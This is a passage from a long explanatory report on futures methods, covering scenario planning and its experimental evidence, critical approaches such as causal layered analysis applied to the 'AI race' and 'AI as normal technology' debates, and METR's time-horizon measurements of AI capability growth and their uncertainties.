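
The board chooses the lease with the right to expand. It is the best option in only one of the four scenarios, but it never costs more than $8 million, while each of the others could cost $30 million or more. If the board thought Full Wards had more than a two-thirds chance, and the other three scenarios were equally likely, the 600-bed lease would be cheaper on average.

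Finally, the board picks *signposts*. It might decide to add beds if, after five years, more than 90% of its beds are occupied and fewer than one in ten eligible patients is treated at home. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a more elaborate system used by the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. Fifteen experts met every quarter to narrow about 100 signals to the 20 or 30 most relevant. One of these, a slowdown in companies' use of radio tags to track goods, led the agency to adjust its logistics plans sooner.

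### Testing the official future

Full Wards is the hospital's official future, written out as a scenario like the other three. Wack did the same at Shell, where the first of the 1971 scenarios was taken almost entirely from the old planning system. He thought such a "surprise-free" scenario rarely comes true but that every set needs one. Managers who do not recognise their own outlook anywhere in the set are likely to reject all of it.

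Writing out the official future also forces planners to state what it requires. In 1972 Shell's planners built a scenario in which oil supply kept up with demand, which they called the "three miracles". It required big discoveries in every region at once, exporters willing to exhaust their reserves for money they could not spend, and no war or accident while the system had no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each region at about 30%. If there were five such regions and the results were independent, the chance of success in all five would be about 0.2%. Wack credits this scenario and the others in its set with finally getting top managers' attention, because they showed managers how much they had been assuming.

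The hospital board could likewise list the unlikely conditions that the Full Wards scenario depends on: for thirty years, home treatment does not spread, funding keeps growing, and the hospital can hire enough nurses for 600 beds.

The alternatives to the official future need testing too. In 1973 Shell's planners added two "phantom" scenarios. In one the disruption came five years late, roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and in the other it came fifteen years late, roughly the time needed to pay for the facility. Managers could use these scenarios to estimate how much they would regret preparing for a crisis that did not arrive. In the hospital's table, that regret is the $8 million a year that the flexible lease costs if Full Wards comes true.

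### Alternatives to two axes

Two axes leave out many uncertainties. General morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle many more. The group lists the important factors and a few possible states for each. Six factors with three states each give 3⁶, or 729, combinations. That is too many to discuss individually, so the group checks which pairs of states could exist together. There are only 135 pairs to check, and each impossible pair eliminates the 81 combinations that contain it. The group then picks a few contrasting futures from the remaining combinations.

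This method records why the group ruled out each future, and it can produce combinations that nobody would have thought of. But it still depends on the group's judgement. If everyone wrongly believes that generous funding and empty wards cannot coexist, they will rule out every future that contains both.

Backcasting starts from a goal and works backwards. Suppose the hospital wants to treat half of its patients at home in twenty years. It would ask what must be in place after fifteen years, after ten and after five, until it reaches something it has to do now, such as training nurses for home visits. The method suits an organisation that knows what it wants and has some power to achieve it. It does not show whether outside conditions will allow the plan to work, so planners sometimes test the plan against a set of scenarios.

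Researchers at Oxford start from the assumptions of the people who will use the scenarios. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call the future implied by an organisation's current strategy its "ghost scenario", which is close to what GBN called the official future. Planners uncover it much as a GBN facilitator would, but then choose the few assumptions that matter most and build scenarios that contradict them.

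Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, tried this in early 2025. Its strategy team narrowed its assumptions to two: how far AI would replace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. Workshop groups received cards with opposing statements and had to map a believable path to 2040, ten years past the end of the strategy. The company got the ghost scenario and three alternatives. The result looks much like a two-axis grid, but the uncertainties came from the company's own plan instead of a general list of forces.

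At Fazer, a Finnish food company, the same approach produced a scenario in which measures against climate change fail and harvests suffer. Managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, and now also saw it as a threat to their raw materials. Ramirez's co-authors include a manager from each company, so these are participants' accounts and not independent evaluations.

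### Experiments on the effects of scenarios

Most evidence for scenario planning consists of stories like these. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* tells another, in which a scenario convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such success stories extremely weak scientific evidence because they don't show how the method works or what its limits are.

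Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. In the first, from 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins or market share for a strategic issue they had chosen, with a confidence range for each. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios. That would be an improvement if the first ranges were too narrow, as people's ranges often are. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges after any long discussion of the subject.

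Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts covering five decades, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ because of the control group or how well the students knew the subjects. It is also possible that reading a story about the future makes people feel they understand it, while building several makes them more cautious.

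The third experiment, reported in Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently between the same options when their wording changes, for instance from gains to losses. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

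Phadnis and colleagues then ran experiments with experts who were making real recommendations. At a state transport department, executives and government planners judged 16 possible investments in roads, railways and other infrastructure over thirty years. The researchers grouped the experts by type of employer and, within each group, randomly assigned each expert to one scenario. The experts studied that scenario, discussed it for a morning, and then saw how the investments fared in the other scenarios. Before and after, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

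The researchers could compare 343 pairs of answers from before and after the workshop. In 55% of them, the expert had changed the recommendation, the level of confidence, or both. The share of answers supporting the investments fell from 80% to 73%. Overall confidence hardly changed, with experts "highly certain" in 158 answers before the workshop and 157 after it. At an ocean port, where experts judged 15 investments, 198 of 285 answers changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

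These workshops had no control group either. People who answer the same question twice often change their answers for no particular reason, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than the fact that answers changed. Experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had studied, and less favourable if it was not. Chance decided who studied which scenario, so prior opinions are unlikely to explain this, though the group discussions may have contributed. Presenting only one scenario is therefore risky, because it pulls people towards whatever would work in that future. After seeing several scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible ways of making the investments.

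Two later experiments also found that scenarios changed people's choices. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Those given scenarios more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, found that analysing multiple scenarios helped players in a business simulation abandon a previously successful strategy when they needed to.

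The experiments are therefore better evidence that scenarios change choices than that scenarios have any general effect on confidence. Whether the new choices are better depends on the case. Flexible and cautious options usually require giving something up, and an organisation whose official future turns out to be correct will have done so for protection it did not need.

### Objections and practitioners' replies

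Critics object that scenario sets stay too close to the present. FoAM, which uses the two-axis method, concedes that the results tend to be caricatures of today and seldom very surprising. For example, Shell's planners were looking for a shock, but the $6.15 price in their "Energy Crisis" scenario was still too low. Computer models can add to the problem. Wilkinson and Kupers describe a world energy model that Shell built for its 2007 scenarios. Within a few years, the model had failed to fit the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident.

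Practitioners reply that they can recruit people who do not share the organisation's assumptions, and Wack spent years cultivating such contacts. They can also set the scenarios further in the future than the plan, as Unum did. Schoemaker and Phadnis advise planners to collect signals that fit none of their scenarios, since these may show that the whole set needs revision. These precautions are sensible but limited, because managers will only use scenarios they find believable, and some of the most important changes seem unbelievable in advance.

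A second objection is that people choose the scenario they find most comfortable. Shell commonly used three scenarios in the mid-1970s, and managers treated the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 the company normally used two. An even number leaves no middle scenario, but people can still choose the one they find most comfortable. During the dot-com boom, Kleiner wrote four scenarios for an internet provider. Three promised easy success, and in the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. His clients would not take Gruel seriously, and the company did not survive.

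Shell's planners tried to avoid this by not writing one good future and one bad one. Fazer required each of its businesses to set out the main issues it would face in every scenario, which makes an unwelcome scenario harder to skip. Some organisations may not be ready for the exercise. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful project with a failed one and suggests that interviews beforehand can reveal whether managers are avoiding a difficult decision. The suggestion is useful but tentative, because it rests on only two cases.

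The hardest objection to answer is that it is difficult to tell whether scenario planning has worked. A planner who writes several scenarios can find some resemblance to almost any outcome. Kleiner, for instance, lists the fall of the Soviet Union among the events that Shell's planners flagged in advance, while Schoemaker and Phadnis list the fall of the Berlin Wall among those that Shell missed. One study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful companies may be more likely to use it.

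Many practitioners answer that accuracy is the wrong test of scenario planning. One member of Shell's team described the team as the managers' "personal trainers", not forecasters. That fairly describes their aim, but an organisation can still measure the effects of training. It could record which option it prefers before and after the exercise, and how each would have turned out.

A chemical company that Schoemaker and Phadnis call Alchemy did something close to this. In about 2011 it tested its supply-chain plans for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios and prioritised projects that suited several of them. By mid-2014 those projects were going well, while the company was suspending projects that suited only one. This is encouraging, but the favoured projects may also have gone well because managers had prioritised them. For a stricter test, the company would have to estimate what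 its original plan would have earned over the same three years.

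## The case for questioning official futures

The hospital board could test its lease against four scenarios without ever asking why its plan was about beds, because the people who run the hospital had chosen the focal question and every scenario was built around it. Critical researchers start by examining that choice. They argue that people use a picture of the future to decide who gets money and authority long before anyone knows whether it is accurate, so it matters who made the picture and whom it serves.

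According to course material from Aalborg University, for example, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a "normal" technology, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. Danish officials have to choose between these approaches years before anyone can know which description is right.

A more expensive case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to destroy Soviet missiles with lasers in orbit. Richard Slaughter, a futurist who helped develop the critical school, discusses it in *Critical Futures Study and Worldview Design* (2023), a revised version of a 1991 text. Supporters called the system a shield, which made it sound purely protective. Slaughter considered it unworkable, but the government spent huge sums on it. In his view, officials found it more rational to build a shield than to examine the fears that made them want one.

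Slaughter uses "critical" to mean looking beneath a problem for the assumptions that produce it, rather than being hostile. He tells of a school principal whose refrigerator broke because a single component failed. No replacement part was on sale, so the principal had to buy a new refrigerator. Slaughter traces the problem to planned obsolescence, a practice households cannot fix themselves, in which manufacturers design goods so that customers must replace them.

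Scenario planners have official futures too. Slaughter's *Beyond the Mundane* examines "The Long Boom", which Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden published in *Wired* in 1997. They described a boom driven by new technology, with the world economy growing by 6% a year by 2005. They also listed what could go wrong, including terrorism and a war involving China. Slaughter objects that they confined these dangers to a short list, presented free-market economics as the only alternative, and treated some non-Western cultures mainly as obstacles. Checking the growth forecast in 2005 would not have revealed whose experience Schwartz and Leyden had left out.

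### Polak's image of the future

The idea that images of the future affect the present owes much to the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak. He spent years in hiding as a Jew during the Second World War and, according to Boulding (1970), in *Futurology and the Imaging Capacity of the West*, emerged determined to show that young people could still dream. Forecasters usually treat the future as a product of the past and present, but Polak thought that images of the future also pull the present towards them. According to Boulding's *Why Imagine The Future?*, images inspire intentions, and people, companies and nations then move towards what they imagine through daily choices.

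Polak went much further, claiming that the rise and fall of a society's images "precedes or accompanies" the rise and fall of its culture. The essay *Pull of the Future* notes that he relied more on the philosophy of history than on empirical studies, and tended to select evidence that supported his thesis. His wording also leaves open which causes which, since a society's decline may be what makes its people lose hope. Critical researchers need only the narrower claim that images influence budgets and laws, which is much easier to support.

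### Causal layered analysis

Slaughter had sorted futures work by depth, from popular books about gadgets to research on worldviews. Inayatullah heard him present these levels in Budapest in 1990 and realised they could become the steps of a method. Inayatullah's *Poststructuralism as method* describes how the faculty of education, work and training at Southern Cross University in Australia used the method in 1994.

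The first level is the headline, which Inayatullah (2014) calls the "litany" and defines as the official view of reality. It consists of trends and problems as the news media report them, often exaggerated and rarely questioned. At the university, the headline was that enrolments were falling. The professors saw this as somebody else's problem and thought the government should act, for instance by offering more scholarships.

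The second level is systemic causes. Analysts at this level explain the figures and may dispute them, but they accept how the problem is framed. The participants suggested that the faculty was too busy with research, that students preferred to take jobs during a boom, or that there were fewer potential students. These explanations led to proposals for more research and for partnerships with industry.

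The third level is worldview, the assumptions that make something look like a problem and that persist whoever is in charge. The group discussed whether conventional education still suited the job market or students' experience of the world. If it did not, scholarships would not help much, and the university would have to reconsider its values and structure.

The fourth level is myth or metaphor, the story or picture that gives a worldview its emotional force. Participants contrasted the university as a prison with the university as a garden of knowledge, then used the garden metaphor to imagine the future they wanted.

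The researcher then has to go back up through the levels. *Causal Layered Analysis* warns that otherwise the exercise will produce better categories instead of wiser policies. A faculty that took the garden metaphor seriously would need to decide what to measure besides enrolments, and who should act. Who people expect to act usually depends on the level. At the headline level they look to governments or companies, at the systemic level to partnerships, at the worldview level to voluntary groups, and at the level of myth to leaders or artists.

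Inayatullah is somewhat inconsistent about what the levels mean. In 1998 he wrote that the method privileges none of them, but in 2014 he described each lower level as revealing a deeper cause. The method includes no test of whether a metaphor causes anything. If the number of school leavers near the university had fallen by a fifth, that alone might have explained the drop in enrolments, whether students thought of the university as a prison or a garden.

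### The claim that a nation must win the AI race

Many governments say their country must win an AI race. The White House put the claim in the title of its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*. An analyst could examine this claim at each of the four levels as follows.

The headline is a set of rankings showing which country has the best model, the most computing power or the most private investment. The usual response is to spend more and remove rules that slow companies down, and ministers and the heads of large AI companies are expected to act. The analyst can already ask what the rankings measure, because one country could have the best frontier model while another makes better use of AI in its hospitals and factories.

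At the level of systemic causes, the analyst asks why governments feel they must hurry. AI has military uses, so each government worries about what its rivals will be able to do. Companies that have invested heavily in AI benefit when officials treat their growth as a matter of national security. Each country's spending also gives the others evidence that a race is under way. Solutions at this level include export controls on chips, alliances, and agreements with rivals on inspection. It would be rational to hurry if a six-month lead brought a permanent military advantage, but there would be much less reason to if rivals could catch up before the lead mattered.

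The claim rests on a worldview in which states are rivals, technology advances along a single path, and safety comes from being ahead. Researchers call this kind of shared picture a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a vision of a desirable society, achieved through science and technology, that institutions hold and promote. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 study of nuclear power. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that kept a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development.

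Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach applied the idea to AI in *Talking AI into Being* (2021), which compares the national strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, pointed to international competition, and called for national leadership in response. But the futures they wanted differed widely, in line with their politics, cultures and economies. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring these futures about by investing in them. Their evidence is the text of official documents, which is better evidence of how governments justify the spending than of whether these claims increased it.

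Other worldviews lead to different policies. An official who thinks of AI as a public health problem will see that an accident in one country can harm its neighbours, and may want to help a rival make its systems safer. An official who compares AI to electrification will expect the gains to go to countries that use it well, whoever invented it. The analyst should also ask who is missing from the story of an AI race, such as countries with no frontier models and people who live beside the new data centres.

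As a metaphor, a race has one track, a finishing line and one winner, and a runner who stops to check their shoes will probably lose. The White House plan compares the AI race to the space race, in which the Moon landing was something like a finishing line. AI may not have one, because developers can keep improving their models after any milestone.

Officials who preferred the electrification metaphor would publish different headline figures, such as how many small companies use AI productively. A hostile state's weapons would be just as real under either metaphor, but the analysis is still useful because it breaks "race" into separate claims that people can investigate, including that the rivals want the same thing and that coming second is dangerous.

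### Used futures and the futures triangle

A country that joins the race because larger countries have done so may have what Inayatullah calls a *used future*, an image of the future borrowed, often unknowingly, from someone else. *Six pillars* (Inayatullah, 2008) gives the example of Asian cities that follow the growth pattern that Western cities followed generations earlier, which many Western mayors now regret. The four AI strategies are similar enough to suggest borrowing, but governments facing the same technology could also reach similar conclusions independently.

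A simpler tool is the *futures triangle*, which Inayatullah traces to a 1997 workshop with academics (*The Futures Triangle*, 2023). Participants place a different force at each corner. The pull of the future is an image of a future that people want. The push of the present consists of trends already under way, and Inayatullah asks for numbers on these. The weight of history is whatever resists change, such as bureaucracy or the interests of people who would lose out.

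One large museum wanted to become a "connected museum", with exhibits the public helped create. The trends showed demand for this, but much of the resistance came from inside the museum, because nobody knew what would happen to the curators. The group's scenarios therefore included a mixed museum, where experts would design some exhibits and the public would design others.

Participants can also draw a separate triangle for each competing image of the future. When Inayatullah did this with Brisbane City Council, the obstacles to a green, car-free city were construction and mining interests, while those to a high-tech city were attitudes formed around cars and roads.

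The corners can overlap. Inayatullah concedes that globalisation is a measurable trend, a burden to some people and an ideal to others. The triangle is also a poor tool for detecting anything new, since it starts from images people already have.

### Assumption-based planning

Managers with no patience for myths can question an official future more practically with assumption-based planning. Researchers at RAND developed it for the US Army as the Cold War was ending, when trends had become a poor guide to future threats. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start with an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work.

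The planners first list the plan's assumptions, then pick out the important ones, whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. In a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One important assumption was that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside other nations was not important, because its operations would hardly change if it fought alone. Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing" in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*.

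Next, the planners look for load-bearing assumptions that are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could make it fail within the period of the plan. Dewar and colleagues cite the Swiss watchmakers who made the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity, and lost their dominance of the market to Japanese companies.

The planners then choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming more or less safe. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. They also define *shaping actions*, which help to keep an assumption from failing (or help to make it fail, if that would be welcome), and *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it fails. To find hedging actions, they describe a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and plan for that world.

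The table applies this to a government plan for winning an AI race. The entries are illustrative.

| Load-bearing assumption | How it could fail | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| The leading country will stay ahead | Rivals copy its methods | Rivals match each new frontier model sooner than they matched the last |
| The leader can protect its models | A rival steals a trained model | An investigation confirms a theft |
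| Countries that build the best models gain the most | Countries that buy AI benefit just as much | Productivity rises equally fast in countries that import AI |
| Rivals would never accept limits | A rival comes to fear its own systems | A rival admits foreign inspectors to its data centres |

The first signpost needs careful interpretation, because a rival might hide its best model or exaggerate what it can do. As a shaping action, the government could spend more on protecting its models. As a hedge, it could strengthen its defences in case a rival's models become as capable as its own.

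Assumption-based planning comes closest to critical research when an organisation has suppressed an assumption. The Army's doctrine rested on the assumption that there would still be a separate army in fifteen years, which an army planner would find awkward to question in writing. Dewar and colleagues recommend reviewing even these assumptions, in private if necessary. But their method mostly accepts the organisation's goals, whereas a critical researcher would also ask what the army was for.

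### AI as normal technology

Several leading AI companies describe a future in which AI soon exceeds human ability at most kinds of work. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that belief in imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can, has shaped investment, government policy and economic expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so the term does not imply that AI will have little effect. They reject the tendency in both utopian and dystopian accounts to treat AI as something like a separate species.

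Much of their case depends on separating the stages by which a technology spreads. Narayanan uses programming as an example in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the product to make simple apps, and people adapt more fully only later. Each stage has its own pace, so models could improve quickly while the economy changes over decades. For the same reason, Narayanan warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

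Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. For catastrophic risks, they mainly recommend resilience, which means making societies better able to withstand and recover from harm.

The argument is most convincing for organisations such as hospitals and courts, where law and liability slow any change. It is less convincing where people can adopt a tool on their own, or where they hand decisions to AI because checking its work takes too long. Models have improved very fast since April 2025. That does not refute a claim about adoption, but the argument now depends more on the assumption that adoption will stay slow.

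Some replies concern the label. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for systems that can replace people in much of their work within a few decades. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar predicts that the phrase will catch on and that people will misinterpret it. The scholar also points out that the argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

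Narayanan and Kapoor try to prevent some misreadings of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They tell readers who adopted the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they may not have understood it. They also observe that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own almost tautological. This helps to explain why the debate is so hard to settle, and it is a good reason to attach signposts to their essay too, such as a rise in the share of important decisions that organisations let AI make without human approval.

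Governments can assume too little change as easily as companies can assume too much. In early 1999 the Queensland government tried to draw a "snapshot" of life in 2010 to guide its schools, which Slaughter dismissed as an extrapolation limited by the department's existing thinking. A finance ministry that forecasts income tax for thirty years without mentioning AI has also assumed that AI will not change wages much. The idea that AI is a "normal technology" can comfort officials because it lets them keep their existing institutions. Critical researchers should be as suspicious of that comfort as they are of a company's excitement. *Beyond Capitalist Realism* accordingly includes both futures based on present values and futures that depart from current trends in the field's scope.

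### Motives, forecasts and the critics' own futures

Asking who benefits from a claim does not show whether it is true. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens disputes the arguments in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Sceptics similarly point out that AI companies profit from talk of superintelligence. Both observations could be correct, but neither would tell us how fast AI will change the economy.

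A forecaster's motives are still useful for deciding what to check. If the forecaster gains from high numbers, a reader can look for overestimates and omitted costs. When past forecasts are on record, their measured errors are better evidence than suspicion. Many official forecasts outside AI have such a record, but AI companies' forecasts about themselves have a much shorter one.

Another complaint is that causal layered analysis produces nothing anyone can score. Inayatullah accepts that it does not forecast the future, and warns that groups can spend so long questioning a problem that they never design a policy. He recommends combining it with other methods. His aim of making more futures thinkable is reasonable, but a group that has found four worldviews still has to choose between them. Signposts can help when the worldviews lead to different expectations, as they do for the AI race.

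Critics also make forecasts without saying so. Slaughter wrote that the standard Western worldview "leads directly toward the abyss", but gave no date or measure. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a world with artificial intelligence and human minds copied into computers, which Slaughter called a "late-industrial fantasy". Slaughter was right to ask whether anyone should want such a world. But "fantasy" implies that it will not happen, and AI systems now do work that once required skilled programmers and mathematicians. Kurzweil's forecast has held up only in part, since nobody has copied a human mind into a computer, but Slaughter should have given the part about AI more attention.

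Inayatullah acknowledges that his method reflects a particular worldview. Critics can therefore apply it to their own views by asking what they expect to happen, who shares that expectation and what would change their minds.

### Evidence that questioning changes decisions

Most of the evidence comes from people who ran the workshops. Inayatullah reports that one group working on the future of energy changed its global strategy from "We know what is best for the customer" to letting customers choose their own energy mix. Professors at BRAC University in Bangladesh decided that a clear picture of the future student would help them attract funding, and he says they succeeded. He does not compare these groups with others that used a different method, so the professors might have attracted the funding anyway. Scenario planning has stronger evidence, because researchers have tested it in at least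 a few controlled experiments.

Army planners used assumption-based planning for doctrine and personnel. Dewar and colleagues call it a success because planners found it useful, which is a lenient test. They acknowledge that a stricter test would be difficult, arguing that even following a single plan for years would prove little unless the organisation also had a competing plan to compare it with.

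Inayatullah's account of another workshop, which failed, may be more informative. He ran it at Southern Cross University with senior managers who were facing a cut in government funding. They produced four scenarios and agreed on a preferred future, a mix of a virtual university and traditional scholarly values. Yet he calls it the most difficult and least satisfying of all his analyses. The managers found it nearly impossible to think about money except in administrative terms, because their jobs depended on thinking that way. The managers of an AI company, whose salaries and shares depend on its official future, would probably find the exercise just as hard.

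## How far trends have carried forecasts of AI capabilities

Farmer and Lafond could test extrapolation on long cost records for 53 technologies. AI forecasters have about seven years of data on the measure they cite most, the time horizon, and they disagree about whether progress has been regular enough to extrapolate. This question matters to governments because, according to Fox in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart of time horizons is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

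### How METR builds a time horizon

A reader cannot tell from a benchmark score of 60% what work a model can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. They combined two existing collections of software and research tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter tasks, and timed people with relevant expertise doing them.

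According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

METR gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model it fitted a logistic curve, the S-shape that forecasters also use for growth with a ceiling. Here the curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer:

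p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as t grows. When t equals h, p is one half. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from four to eight.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks.

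Because the curve is so shallow, the headline figure depends heavily on the success rate METR chose. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. At 95% success, the same curve would give Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes, although this figure relies more on the curve's fitted shape than on direct measurement.

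Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitted an exponential curve. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

### How the doubling time changed

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models and recalculated the doubling time for three periods. The table shows the doubling times in days.

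| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR rounds the long-run doubling time of 196 days up to seven months. That figure stayed the same because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. Recent models improved faster than the long-run trend on both the old and new tasks, but switching to the new tasks alone also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, steepening the trend between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

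METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten each year, compared with just over three for doubling every seven months.

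But the new doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024. The figures fit a change of pace in 2023 or 2024 much better than continuous acceleration since then.

### Extending the trend

The frontier time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Extending the seven-month doubling trend twenty months, to November 2026, would have given a forecast of about 7 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is almost four times as long. Growth from 1 to 27 hours in twenty months requires a doubling every 4.2 months.

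The same calculation works forwards. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The number of doublings needed to reach a target is log₂(target / 27).

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 2.6 | about 9 months (September 2027) | about 18 months (June 2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | about 22 months (autumn 2028) | about 43 months (mid-2030) |

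An error in the starting figure has a fairly small effect on the dates. If the true horizon today were half of 27 hours, every date in the table would be later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the new rate. Starting errors also had a fairly small effect for the fast-moving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. The choice of doubling time matters more, and its effect is larger for later dates. It moves the date for a working month by nine months and the date for a working year by 21 months.

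Such calculations are less reliable when the tasks change. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* puts the best horizon in April 2026 at 17 hours, on the older tasks. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to about 65 hours by November, but the November figure is 27. This does not necessarily mean progress slowed, because the November tasks are harder and the figure covers only public models. But a forecaster cannot draw a trend line through the two figures. The 4.2-month doubling time above also combines results from different tasks, so it is only a rough check. It is safer to calculate the growth rate from models that attempted the same tasks.

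A month-long task may also differ from a one-hour task in more than length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, notes that several people can't usefully split up the work of fixing one small bug, but teams divide month-long software projects all the time. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them up, and the measured horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

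### Human times and wide intervals

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on just five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

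In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects to the sample of people METR timed, calling it exceedingly small and biased towards METR's peers. If those people were unusually fast, every task would look shorter than it is for an ordinary professional and models' horizons would be too short, while an unusually slow sample would make the horizons too long.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without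 changing its slope.

The analysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter, and progress slower, than they really are. No one can check this unless METR releases more data.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

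The interval was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated. According to Cotra, it contained 19 software-engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves nearly every task, few remain that can show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

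Marcus answers that the benchmark still has plenty of room to measure progress if one demands 80% or 95% success. A stricter standard would keep the benchmark useful for longer, but it would also make faulty tasks matter more, because a few of them could keep an excellent model below 95%. In January METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors.

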